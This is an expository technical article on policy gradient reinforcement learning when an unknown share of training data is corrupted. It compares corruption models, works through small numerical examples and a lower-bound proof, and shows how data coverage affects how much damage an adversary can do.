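# Robust policy optimisation when the amount of data corruption is unknown

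## Policy gradient learning and corrupted data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trying them out and recording the resulting rewards. Policy gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that keep an explicit decision rule, called the policy, and use the recorded data to estimate which small adjustments to it will raise the total reward.

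A system that learns from the open world collects plenty of wrong data, which make its estimates wrong. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2021) mentions a chatbot that a small group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks, and recommendation systems that rank a product too high because of a few fake clicks and reviews. Corruption means any change to the rewards, transitions or labels that the learner receives, whether deliberate or caused by a faulty sensor. Theorists measure the amount either as a fraction ε of the episodes or as a total budget C. Whoever runs the learner usually knows neither number. Much of the work therefore studies level-agnostic algorithms, whose settings do not depend on the corruption level, and how good a policy they can still find.

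### States, values and gaps

The standard model of the learner's environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a distribution over initial states. The process is called Markov because the next state's probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

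*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses a three-state example small enough to compute by hand. The agent starts at a fork and picks action 1 or action 2. Each action can lead to a good state or a bad state, and from there the agent returns to the fork. Leaving the good state gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. Suppose that action 1 reaches the good state 80% of the time and action 2 reaches it 20% of the time, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9.

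A policy π gives a probability to each action in each state. Its value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward. The action value Q(s,a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Take the policy that flips a fair coin at the fork:

- V at the fork is 0.9/(1 − 0.81) × 0.5, or about 2.37.
- Q for action 1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 2.37, or about 2.64.
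- Q for action 2 is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 2.37, or about 2.10.

The best policy always picks action 1 and has a value of 3.79, so the coin-flipper's optimality gap (the best policy's expected return minus its own) is 1.42.

An episode is one run through the environment. Jin, Wang and colleagues fix its length in advance in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019). Zhang and colleagues instead stop each run with probability 1 − γ after every step and add up the rewards without discounting. The expected total equals the expected discounted return, because a run reaches step t with probability γᵗ. Each episode in Zhang and colleagues' method yields one data point consisting of a state, an action, and a noisy estimate of the action's value.

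Regret is the sum of the optimality gaps of all the policies the learner plays. A learner that flips coins for 100 episodes has a regret of 142. Dividing regret by the number of policies gives the average gap, which is also the expected gap of a learner that finishes by picking one of its past policies at random. A bound on regret therefore gives a bound on the expected gap of that final policy. Gaps and regret both refer to the uncorrupted environment, so rewards that an adversary invented do not count.

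### One update of natural policy gradient

A log-linear policy chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(s,a)), where φ(s,a) is a list of numerical features describing the state and action, and θ is the list of parameters to learn. The plain policy gradient method moves θ along the gradient of V. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows where this method gets stuck. With one parameter per state and action, the gradient for an action scales with how often the policy visits the state and with the probability it already gives the action, so updates barely change the probabilities of rare actions, even good ones.

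Natural policy gradient (NPG), which Sham Kakade proposed in 2001, rescales the slope by a matrix that measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each parameter. This cancels both factors and leaves a rule that multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its value, the same rule as the classical multiplicative weights method from online learning. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with exact values and a large enough step size, the gap falls below α within 2/((1 − γ)²α) updates, regardless of the number of states. For γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this is 2,000 updates.

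A real learner has no exact values and must estimate them, so each update has two steps.

1. **Fit.** Collect M episodes with the current policy, each giving a state sᵢ, an action aᵢ and a noisy return Q̂ᵢ. Find the vector w, of length at most W, that minimises the sum of (Q̂ᵢ − w·φ(sᵢ,aᵢ))². This is ordinary linear regression with a cap on the size of the answer.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply each probability π(a|s) by exp(η w·φ(s,a)), then divide by the total so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The number η is the step size.

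Start from the coin-flipper, suppose the fit is perfect, and set η = 1. The exponentials of 2.64 and 2.10 are about 14.0 and 8.2. Half of each is 7.0 and 4.1, which add up to 11.1, so the new probabilities are 0.63 for action 1 and 0.37 for action 2. The policy's value rises from 2.37 to 2.74 and its gap shrinks from 1.42 to 1.05. (The proofs use a far smaller η and many more updates.)

Only the difference between the two fitted values matters, because adding 5 to both would change nothing after the division. One can therefore fit the advantage, Q minus V, instead of Q. Agarwal and colleagues use the name NPG only for the version that fits the advantage. They call the other version Q-NPG, and note that the two are the same when the linear fit has no error. Zhang and colleagues fit Q but call the method NPG.

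### The linear-Q assumption

Linear regression is a sensible way to estimate Q only if Q is linear in the features, which the theory assumes. For every policy π, there must be a vector w of length at most W such that Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w for all states and actions. Every feature vector φ(s,a) must also have length at most 1.

Two familiar classes of problem satisfy this. In a tabular problem, with finitely many states and actions, φ(s,a) can be a list with a 1 in the place belonging to the pair (s,a) and 0 everywhere else. Then w is simply the table of Q values, and W grows roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The second class is the linear Markov decision process, in which the rewards and the transition probabilities are themselves linear in φ. There r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ and P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s′) for some unknown θ and μ (this θ describes the rewards and has nothing to do with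 the policy's parameters). Substituting both into the definition of Q gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) = φ(s,a)·[θ + γ Σ μ(s′) V(s′)],

with both sums running over the next states s′. The bracket is the required w. It changes with the policy, since V does, but the linearity stays. Jin and colleagues prove the same fact for episodes of fixed length, and stress that their assumption concerns how the environment generates data and does not make the policy linear.

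This is still a strong assumption, because it has to hold for every policy the learner might reach during training, not just the best one. There is no reason to expect it to hold for a robot simulator with hand-picked features.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the clean rewards have a mean between 0 and 1 and a variance of at most σ². A single clean reward may still be very large or very negative, so a learner cannot treat an extreme value as proof of corruption.

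### One false episode in a hundred

Go back to the fork. The learner runs 100 episodes from it, 50 with each action first, and the clean returns happen to average out at their true values, 2.64 and 2.10. With tabular features the regression just computes these two averages. Now an adversary replaces the return of one episode that began with action 1 by some number R. The fitted value of action 1 becomes

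(49 × 2.64 + R)/50,

and this drops below 2.10 as soon as R is less than about −24. With R = −100 the fitted value is 0.59. The same update as before then gives action 1 a probability of 0.18 instead of 0.63, and the gap grows from 1.42 to 2.33. The learner has moved firmly in the wrong direction on the strength of one episode.

More data do not help if the corrupted share stays the same. Ten thousand episodes with a hundred corrupted in this way would have the same averages. The cap W on the length of w does not help either, because in this example it shrinks both fitted values by the same factor and keeps their order. The damage depends on the size of the false reward. If the adversary had to keep its rewards between 0 and 1, the lowest return it could give that episode would be 0, and the fitted value of action 1 would have fallen only from 2.64 to 2.59.

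Zhang and colleagues tested essentially this attack on TRPO, a widely used neural-network relative of NPG, in six simulated control tasks from the MuJoCo benchmarks. In 1% of episodes they reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by a constant δ, which they tuned between 1 and 64 to do the most damage. The most damaging value was 64 in every task. TRPO learned well on clean data but failed completely under the tuned attack. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, it withstood δ values of 1, 2 and 4. In a separate demonstration with δ = 100, a two-legged simulated runner called Half-Cheetah learned to run backward.

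Flipping the sign of a representative 1% of returns and multiplying them by δ scales the average by 0.99 − 0.01δ, which is negative once δ passes 99. This helps explain the backward runner. TRPO also failed at δ = 64, where the average still has the right sign and about a third of its true size, probably because the noise from a few enormous returns is enough to ruin the fit. An adversary that chooses its target needs a much smaller multiplier. At the fork, flipping the sign of one return of action 1 and multiplying it by a little over nine swaps the ranking. The experiment used three random seeds per setting and a simple attack, so it shows how easily an unprotected learner breaks but provides little evidence about the worst an adversary could do.

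### Two other problems called robust reinforcement learning

The adversary alters the data the learner receives during training but leaves the environment unchanged, and the researcher then evaluates the trained policy in the clean environment. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes attacks during training from attacks after deployment. The term "robust reinforcement learning" more often refers to two better-known problems, both of which belong to the second category.

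One of them concerns an environment that may differ at deployment from the one in training. A designer who trains a robot in a simulator, say, may not trust the simulator's physics. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to write down a set of plausible environments around the simulator and look for the policy with the best worst-case return over the set. Grand-Clément applies this to the fork. Suppose the designer knows only that one of the two actions always reaches the good state and the other never does. Among policies that ignore the past, the best choice is then to flip a coin, which with γ = 0.9 guarantees 2.37. Always taking the right action would earn 4.74. (A policy with a memory can flip once, see where it lands and act on that from then on, for 4.29.)

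As Zhang and colleagues point out, a policy built for the worst case performs worse than necessary when nothing has changed. A learner facing corrupted data need not have this drawback, because its policy only has to do well in the one true environment. With clean data, it ought to do as well as an ordinary learner.

The other problem is an attack on the agent's observations after training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (a different Zhang and a different Chen), study an agent that observes a falsified state while the true state is unchanged. For example, a car that steers by a wrong GPS reading may hit a wall. In their three-state example, the policy that is best without an adversary gets no reward once an adversary falsifies its observations, while a policy that acts at random still gets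 some. They also prove that the loss from such an attack is at most a constant times the largest change in action probabilities that a permitted falsification can cause. Their training method therefore penalises policies that react sharply to small changes in their observations.

That penalty does not help a learner trained on false rewards, because a policy can respond very smoothly to its observations and still have learned to run backward. A learner unaffected by any of the false episodes in training may also end up with a policy that a single bad sensor reading can disrupt. The optimality gap would not measure this weakness, since it assumes that the agent sees the true state.

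## Models of corruption and the best guarantee any learner can have

Every guarantee about corrupted data holds against one particular kind of adversary, and papers that use the same symbols, ε and C, often assume quite different adversaries. These differ in what they may change, whether they move before or after the learner acts, how large each change may be, how the changes are totalled, and what they know.

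### A share of the episodes

Zhang and colleagues took their model from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is bad. In the original model, the adversary sees the finished dataset, knows which method the statistician will use, and rewrites a fraction ε of the entries however it likes. Online learning has no finished dataset, so the model must also specify the order in which the learner and the adversary act.

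In this version, a strong adversary knows the environment and the algorithm and has seen every past interaction. At each step it sees the state, the learner's action, and the reward and next state that the environment produces. It then decides whether to replace the reward with any real number and the next state with any other state. Its only constraint is that it may corrupt at most εK of the K learning episodes.

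The adversary can change any number of steps within a corrupted episode. The learner gets one data point from each episode, so in practice the adversary can choose any state, action and return for εK data points. For the result on bounded corruption, Zhang and colleagues also require false rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

### A budget

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) measures corruption by the number of corrupted episodes, C, instead of a fixed share. An adversary picks the rewards and transitions in those episodes, and the learner does not know C. All C may come at the start, which does lasting damage to standard algorithms that explore early. The adversary can use everything that happened in earlier episodes but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it must choose its false environment before the episode begins.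 This helps a learner that randomises, because the adversary uses up one of its C episodes before it knows which action the learner will draw.

Counting corrupted episodes treats a rating that is off by 0.01 the same as a completely fabricated one. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore state their bounds in terms of the total size of the changes to rewards and to transitions. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, combine both kinds of change into one number, C. They scale rewards so that an episode of H steps earns between 0 and 1 in total, and they require corrupted rewards to stay in the normal range. For each episode, they take the largest shift that corruption could cause in the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the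 next state, over all states, actions and assignments of values between 0 and 1 to the next states. They multiply this shift by H to get the episode's corruption, c, and add up c over all episodes to get C.

They also use a second total, √(T·Σc²), where T is the number of episodes and c is the amount of corruption in each episode. This total is larger than the plain sum when the corruption is concentrated in a few episodes. If 100 episodes out of 10,000 have c = 1 and the rest are clean, the plain sum is 100 and the second total is 1,000. If all 10,000 episodes have c = 0.01, both totals are 100.

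Two other papers vary when the adversary acts. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, study bandits, problems with a single state where each round consists of one choice and one reward. Their adversary knows the probability of each choice but not the choice itself. It can change the average reward of every action, and the largest change counts against its budget even if the learner picks another action. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, let the adversary see the state and action before altering the transition probabilities. It cannot send the learner to a state that the original probabilities ruled out, and only changes at the states and actions the learner visits count against its budget.

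### Corruption by chance

In Huber's mixture model, which also comes from robust statistics, corruption happens at random with a fixed probability ε. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) applies this model to rewards. At each step the learner receives the true reward with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise a draw from a distribution the adversary chooses. That distribution may depend on the past and on the current state and action, and its values may be arbitrarily large. The transitions are never corrupted, and ε must be below one half.

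This ε is a share of steps, so it is not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' share of episodes. At ε = 0.01, an episode of ten steps contains at least one false reward with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

Random label flips need no adversary at all. Every reward is 0 or 1, and with a fixed probability ρ the learner receives the wrong one. An action with true success rate r then appears to succeed at the rate

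(1 − ρ)r + ρ(1 − r) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)r.

If two actions succeed 80% and 20% of the time and the flip rate ρ is 0.1, the learner sees success rates of 0.74 and 0.26. The difference shrinks from 0.6 to 0.48, but the order stays the same for any ρ below one half. The same holds for long episodes if every step has the same flip rate and the policy does not affect how long an episode lasts. The learner needs more data because the signal is weaker, but with enough data it still finds the best policy. This result fails if the flip rate varies between actions, as it may with the automatic verifiers that grade language models in training.

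| Model | What may change | When the adversary moves | Size of a change | How the total adds up | What the adversary knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share ε of episodes | Rewards and next states | At each step, after the action and the true outcome | Any | Corrupted episodes, at most εK | Environment, algorithm, full history, current outcome |
| C corrupted episodes | Rewards and transitions | Before the episode | Rewards stay in the normal range | Corrupted episodes | Past episodes |
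| Summed shifts C | Rewards, transitions or both | Before the learner acts; in one variant, after | Rewards stay in the normal range | Sizes of all shifts | Past rounds; in some variants also the action or its probabilities |
| Huber's mixture | Rewards | Whenever a coin allows it | Any | Expected share ε of steps | Past, current state and action |
| Random flips | Rewards of 0 or 1 | No adversary | From 0 to 1 or back | Expected share ρ of rewards | Nothing |

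### A hostile chatbot user

The chatbot that Twitter users led astray is a good test case for these models. Each conversation is an episode. The state is the text so far, the action is the bot's reply, and the user's next message produces the next state. A thumbs up or down can be the reward. Zhang and colleagues note that a hostile user controls everything the bot receives until the conversation ends.

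The ε-fraction model fully covers this user, since the user reads each reply before answering and the whole conversation counts once, however long it is. If anything, the model allows a stronger adversary than needed. No ordinary user knows the learning algorithm and its full history, and a thumbs button cannot send a reward of −1,000, so a model with bounded corruption is enough for this case.

In the model with C corrupted episodes, the adversary must commit before the conversation starts, but it can commit to a complete plan with an answer to every possible reply. This describes a troll who arrives with an agenda fairly well. It is less accurate for someone who turns hostile only when the bot gives a certain answer, because every conversation in which this person was ready to turn hostile counts as corrupted, even if the bot never gave that answer.

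Summing the sizes of the shifts distinguishes a troll from a user who rates slightly too harshly. By Wei and colleagues' measure, a ten-turn conversation in which a troll invents every message and rating can use up as much as 10 × (1/10 + 1) = 11 units of C, while the harsh rater uses up very little. Maity and Mitra's form of Huber's mixture does not describe a troll well, because it leaves the messages unchanged and corrupts each turn independently. Like random flips, it is a better model of a rating button that sometimes misfires.

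### Converting between ε and C

When corruption is measured in episodes, C = εK. Substituting this into some bounds that look sensible shows that they give no useful guarantee when a constant share of episodes is corrupted.

Suppose that no episode can have a gap above 1, so that regret over K episodes is at most K. A bound of C√K, ignoring constants, is useful if C stays small. With C = 10 and a million episodes, it limits regret to 10,000, or an average gap of 0.01. If 1% of the episodes are corrupted, however, C grows with K. Over 10,000 episodes C is 100 and the bound is 10,000, which is no better than the trivial bound K. Over a million episodes C is 10,000 and the bound is ten million, ten times the largest regret possible. In general, if a fraction ε of the episodes is corrupted, the bound on the average gap is C√K/K = ε√K, which grows with K.

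Zhang and colleagues make this complaint about the earlier work. They give Lykouris and colleagues' regret as C√T for tabular problems and C²√T for linear ones. These bounds become uninformative once C reaches the order of √T and T^(1/4) respectively, which is 1,000 and about 32 for a million episodes. The corruption budget itself doesn't cause the problem, since a bound of √K + C gives an average gap of 1/√K + ε, which approaches ε as K grows. Wei and colleagues later proved a bound of that form against an adversary that moves before the learner.

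There is no such fixed conversion between summed shifts and the share of corrupted episodes. A shift of 0.01 in every episode gives C = 0.01K, although the corrupted share is 100%. If corrupted rewards have no limit, a single episode can exceed any budget measured by size. In the example with success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, randomly flipping 10% of the rewards shifts both averages by 0.06. C is then 0.06K and grows in proportion to the data, even though the flips never change which action looks best. A bound in terms of C is the same for these random flips as for a deliberate attack of the same size.

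### Three meanings of "unknown level"

Papers differ in what they guarantee when the amount of corruption is unknown. The most literal guarantee is that the user doesn't have to supply ε. Zhang and colleagues prove this for NPG, where ε appears in the bound on the gap but not in the step size or the number of episodes per update. The step size depends on the number of updates and on W, the cap on the length of the fitted vector. The number of episodes depends on the noise in the rewards and on how well the starting distribution covers the states and actions a good policy visits. Their method for unbounded corruption has a guarantee only while the corrupted share of each update's data stays below a fixed constant.

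SAMBA, the bandit algorithm that Liu and colleagues analyse, also needs no value for C. But its step size has to be smaller than Δ/(r* − Δ), where r* is the best action's average reward and Δ is its lead over the second best. If the two best actions average 0.80 and 0.75, the limit is 0.05/0.75, or about 0.067. So the user must know roughly how large Δ is before running the algorithm, which seems hardly easier than knowing C.

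"Unknown" can also mean that the guarantee depends on the corruption that actually occurs rather than on a preset ceiling. Ye and colleagues let the user choose a tolerance C̄. If the true C is below it, the regret bound grows with √T plus a multiple of C̄, so a cautious user gets a weaker guarantee even when the data are clean. If C is above it, only the trivial bound remains. Maity and Mitra need ε or an upper bound on it, and the corruption term in their guarantee grows with the square root of the value entered. Entering 4% when the true value is 1% doubles that term. They describe removing the need for this input as an open problem.

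A third group of methods tries several guesses at C at once. Lykouris and colleagues run learners of increasing tolerance to corruption side by side. The less tolerant ones find good actions quickly but are easily misled, and the more tolerant ones correct them. Wei and colleagues build each learner for a different guess at C and draw one of them to act in each episode. If the guesses double from 1 upward, 14 of them are enough for 10,000 episodes. The resulting regret bound depends on the true C, not on an assumed upper limit. The method still needs the number of episodes, the permitted probability of failure, a limit on the corruption in any one episode, and a regret formula for each learner that holds whenever its guess is high enough.

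### A limit that no algorithm can beat

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, there is an environment in which a strong adversary who corrupts a share ε of the episodes can force an optimality gap of ε/(2(1 − γ)) with probability at least 1/4. The proof uses only two small environments, M₁ and M₂, and can be illustrated with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

Both environments have three states. The agent starts in s₁, picks action a₁ or a₂, moves to s₂ or s₃, and stays there forever. State s₂ gives a reward of 1 at every step and s₃ gives 0. Action a₂ leads to each state with probability 1/2. The environments differ only in action a₁, which reaches s₂ with probability (1 − ε)/2 = 0.45 in M₁ and (1 + ε)/2 = 0.55 in M₂.

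Reaching s₂ is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10. In M₁ the right choice is a₂, worth 5, while a₁ is worth 4.5. In M₂ the right choice is a₁, worth 5.5, while a₂ is worth 5. The wrong action costs 0.5 in both cases, on a scale where the highest return is 10. As a share of that highest return, the loss is ε/2 for any γ. (The calculation starts discounting on arrival in s₂. If the first reward comes one step after the choice and the discount counts from the choice, every value shrinks by a factor of γ and the gap is 0.45.)

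Next the adversary makes M₁ look like M₂. Suppose a random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, decides where a₁ leads. In M₁ the agent reaches s₂ if U is at most 0.45, and in M₂ if U is at most 0.55. This is a coupling, meaning that the same random number drives both environments while each keeps its correct probabilities. The two outcomes differ only when U falls between 0.45 and 0.55, which happens with probability 0.1, exactly ε. In those episodes M₁ leads to s₃, and the adversary has to report s₂ instead.

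The adversary does not see U, but it can get the same result by randomising. Whenever a₁ leads to s₃, it replaces s₃ by s₂ with probability 0.10/0.55, or about 18%. The apparent success rate of a₁ is then 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.18 = 0.55, as in M₂. The adversary goes on reporting s₂ and rewards of 1 for the rest of such an episode, which does not increase the amount of corruption because the model counts corrupted episodes. It needs to corrupt only 10% of the episodes with a₁ because it acts after seeing where a₁ led. If it had to decide beforehand, it would need to corrupt 18% of them.

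The adversary might still run out of budget. In each of K episodes it needs to step in with probability at most ε, and it may do so εK times in all. If εK is a whole number, the chance that it needs more than εK interventions is at most 1/2, because the median of such a count is at most εK. (The published proof bounds the chance of needing *at least* εK, which can exceed 1/2. Only the chance of needing more matters.)

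Let p be the probability that the learner settles on a₁ when its data look like those of M₂.

- The environment is M₂ and the adversary does nothing. The learner is wrong with probability 1 − p.
- The environment is M₁ and the adversary disguises it. The learner is wrong with probability at least p − 1/2, even if we suppose that it always finds the right answer when the adversary runs out of budget.

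These two probabilities add up to 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. Zhang and colleagues reach 1/4 by multiplying one half by one half, which treats two events as independent when they need not be. Adding the two cases gives the same number without that assumption.

### Why more data do not help

On clean data, the observed success rate of a₁ after 10,000 tries would usually be within 0.01 of the true rate, which is easily close enough to tell 0.45 from 0.50. Under the attack, the observed rate settles at 0.55, and a million more episodes would not correct the error.

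More data make the adversary more reliable. If its budget stays at 10% of the episodes but the two environments differ by 0.09 instead of 0.10, then in 10,000 episodes it needs about 900 interventions, with a standard deviation of about 29, and may make 1,000. It almost never runs out of interventions, so the learner's probability of failure in the worse case rises from 1/4 to nearly 1/2, with a gap of 0.45.

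The limit holds even when the learner knows ε. For example, a learner that knows ε is 0.1 and sees a success rate of 0.55 still has to allow for a true rate of 0.45.

A learner can hedge with a final policy that chooses a₁ or a₂ with equal probability. This policy has a gap of only 0.25 in either environment, so the stated constant applies only to learners that commit to one action. For policies that mix actions, the same argument gives a gap of at least ε/(4(1 − γ)) with probability 1/4. The constant is half as large, but the loss is still proportional to ε.

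The adversary in this proof uses the randomness of the transitions to conceal its corruption. It can do far more damage if the rewards are noisy as well. Maity and Mitra prove that under Huber's mixture any estimate of the action values can be off by an amount proportional to σ√ε/(1 − γ), where σ measures the noise in the clean rewards. For small ε, √ε is much larger than ε.

A simple example shows where the square root comes from. Let ε be 0.01, and suppose an action gives a reward of 10 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.1 and a variance of about 1. An adversary can make a worthless action look identical by inserting a 10 whenever it is allowed to corrupt a reward. If a second action always gives 0.05, the learner cannot tell which action is better. If it faces this choice at every step, a wrong guess loses 0.05 per step, or 0.5 in total at γ = 0.9. The three-state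 environments give a loss of only 0.05 at the same ε. Maity and Mitra note that when the rewards have no noise, the learner can take the median of the rewards it has seen for each state and action. The median is exactly right as long as fewer than half of those rewards are false.

The bound ε/(2(1 − γ)) also does not depend on the size of the problem, whereas bounds on regret can. Ye and colleagues hide one good action among d at each step of an episode of length H, and their adversary makes it look like the others each time the learner tries it. Each disguise uses 2 units of the adversary's budget, which is C per step. The learner must therefore try the good action about C/2 times before it looks any different, and until then it cannot tell which of the d actions is the good one. Given enough episodes, the regret of any algorithm in the worst such environment is at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64.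 Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound for fixed datasets, where the loss grows as coverage gets worse.

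## Data coverage and the starting distribution

Coverage is how well the data represent the states and actions that a good policy visits. When coverage is poor, an adversary can do harm by corrupting only a little data. Poor coverage can also stall a policy gradient method even when all the data are clean.

### A reward too far away

One example is a chain of states numbered 0 to n. In every state the agent can step forward or go back to state 0. Stepping forward in state n keeps the agent there and gives a reward of 1, and all other actions give 0. The agent starts in state 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the learner's first policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 in every state.

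Each episode yields one data point, and the share of data points from state n is 0.45ⁿ, because each step along the chain requires the run to continue (probability 0.9) and the policy to step forward (probability 0.5). For n = 20 the share is about one in nine million, so the learner will probably see no reward in 100,000 episodes. If so, its estimated gradient is 0 and its policy doesn't change. The value of that policy is almost 0, while the value of always stepping forward is 1.22.

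Exact gradients would hardly help, because with one parameter per state and action, every entry of the true gradient is below one millionth. Agarwal and colleagues prove a general version for a chain of H + 2 states with four actions, one of which leads towards the reward. If the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 in every state, then for long chains the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), while the optimality gap is at least about H/8. Many higher derivatives are also exponentially small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions have no guarantee here. However, algorithms that explore systematically, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve the chain with an amount of data that grows only polynomially with its length.

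Natural policy gradient with exact values avoids the problem, since its update cancels the effect of rare visits. But a learner that never reaches state 20 cannot obtain exact values there, because its regression uses only the states and actions in its data.

### Starting somewhere else

The learner can improve coverage by starting training episodes in other states. It uses a starting distribution ν, which gives every state-action pair a probability. The learner draws a pair from ν, puts the environment in that state, takes that action and then follows its current policy. At each step, including the first, it records the current pair with probability 1 − γ. Once it records a pair, it continues from there to estimate the action's value. At least a fraction 1 − γ of the data points therefore comes directly from ν, whatever the current policy does.

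If ν is uniform over the 21 states of the long chain, at least one data point in 210 comes from state 20. From these points, the learner finds that stepping forward in state 20 is rewarded. This raises the value of stepping forward in state 19, then 18, and so on back to state 0.

Training from ν does not change the goal, because some policy is best from every state at once. Agarwal and colleagues make this precise for the plain gradient method whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves. The gap is at most the product of three numbers:

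- 1/(1 − γ);
- the largest ratio, over states, of the best policy's share of time in a state to that state's starting probability;
- the largest gain that the gradient predicts for any change of policy.

A flat gradient can mean that no action is better, or that the policy rarely visits the states where a better action exists. If the starting distribution includes every state the best policy visits, the ratio of that policy's visit frequencies to the starting probabilities is finite, and a flat enough gradient guarantees performance close to the best policy's. For log-linear policies with one parameter per state and action, plain gradient ascent has been proved to eventually reach the best policy if every state has a positive starting probability. The proof leaves open whether it does so otherwise.

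### The relative condition number κ

Comparing visits state by state is a poor measure when there are millions of states. It is also unnecessary with linear features, because data from one state help estimate the values of other states with similar features. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare feature directions instead.

For any distribution v over pairs, let Σ_v be the average of the matrix φ(s,a)φ(s,a)ᵀ when (s,a) follows v. For a vector w, the number wᵀΣ_v w is then the average of (w·φ(s,a))² over v. Let d(s) be the best policy's discounted share of time in state s, that is, (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s), with the sum over all steps t. Pair each of these states with a uniformly random action to get

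d*(s,a) = d(s)/|A|,

where |A| is the number of actions. The relative condition number is

κ = sup over w of (wᵀΣ_{d*} w)/(wᵀΣ_ν w).

Let w be the fitted vector minus the true one. The numerator is then the mean squared error of the fitted values at the best policy's states, and the denominator is the same error under ν, the distribution from which training episodes start. So κ limits how much larger the error can be at the best policy's states than under ν.

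The random actions are there because an update compares actions within a state. An error in the value of the best policy's action can mislead the learner, and so can an error in the value of whatever action the current policy prefers, which changes from update to update. A uniform distribution includes them all. No policy gives an action a probability above 1, which is |A| times its uniform probability 1/|A|, so the mean squared error under any policy's actions is at most |A| times the error under uniform actions. Altogether, the error at the best policy's states can exceed the error over the learner's data by a factor of

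|A|κ/(1 − γ).

With 2 actions, κ = 3.8 and γ = 0.9, the factor is 76. A typical error of 0.01 in the data allows a typical error of about 0.09 at the states that matter. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the factor |A| by fitting advantages directly, but the condition number in that version depends on the policies the learner produces during training.

#### κ on a small chain

With one-hot features, Σ_v is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the probabilities v(s,a). The ratio in the definition becomes

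Σ w(s,a)² d*(s,a) / Σ w(s,a)² ν(s,a).

This is largest when w is zero everywhere except at the pair with the highest ratio of d* to ν. So κ is the largest value of d(s)/(|A| ν(s,a)) over all pairs.

If the chain is shortened to n = 7, it has 8 states and 16 pairs. The best policy spends 10% of its discounted time in state 0, 9% in state 1, 8.1% in state 2, and so on down to 5.3% in state 6. It spends the remaining 47.8% in state 7. Halving these numbers gives d* for each pair, which is 0.239 in state 7. If ν gives every pair the same probability, 1/16, then κ = 0.239 × 16, or about 3.8. If ν always starts in state 0, the pairs in state 7 have probability zero and κ is infinite.

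With one-hot features, the smallest possible κ is 1, which occurs when ν equals d*. Learning can still succeed when κ is infinite. Even a learner that always starts in state 0 sometimes reaches state 7. Agarwal and colleagues remark that their proof only needs the visits of the policies actually played to cover d*. They state the condition in terms of ν because ν is fixed in advance.

### Rare states are cheap to corrupt

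Suppose a share q of the data comes from one state, and an adversary that can corrupt a share ε of all the data corrupts only observations of that state. The corrupted share of the state's observations is then ε/q. If q is no larger than ε, the adversary can corrupt all of them, and no averaging or filtering will recover the truth from them.

This example is illustrative, not a published result. A learner on the short chain always starts in state 0, chooses actions by coin flip, and must learn its policy from one batch of 10,000 episodes. The adversary may corrupt 50 of them (0.5%). Only a fraction 0.45⁷ of the data, about 37 points, comes from state 7, so the adversary can usually rewrite all of it. The altered data show no reward for stepping forward and a reward of 1 on every step after going back, all within the normal range. Even if the learner gets every other state right, it walks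 to state 7, turns back and starts again, for ever. It earns 0, while the best policy earns 4.78.

If half the episodes start in state 7 and the rest are split equally among the other states, always with a random first action, state 7 supplies about 1,050 data points, half for each action. Fifty false episodes of going back, which average ten steps with a reward of 1 on each, raise that action's average return to about 1. Stepping forward still averages about 1.8, so the learner still ranks the two actions correctly.

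An error adds more to the gap in states that the best policy visits more often. The gap is the sum over states of d(s) times the loss per visit, divided by 1 − γ. In state 7 the loss is 1 per visit, which adds 0.478 × 1/0.1 = 4.78. An equally rare state where the best policy spends 1% of its time would add only 0.1 for the same loss per visit.

These two effects multiply, so if the best policy spends a share p of its time in a state where a share ε/q of the data is corrupted, the damage is roughly proportional to ε × p/q. When the data follow ν, κ measures the ratio p/q, apart from the factor for actions. An adversary that knows the environment will look for the state where this ratio is largest. With clean data, the learner can make up for a large κ by collecting more episodes, but this does not lower ε/q.

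The illustration concerns a single batch. A learner that keeps collecting data will reach state 7 more often as its earlier choices improve, and 50 false episodes in 10,000 will then no longer be enough. On the chain with n = 20, however, a few false episodes could keep the learner from ever moving towards the reward, so it would still rarely reach state 20.

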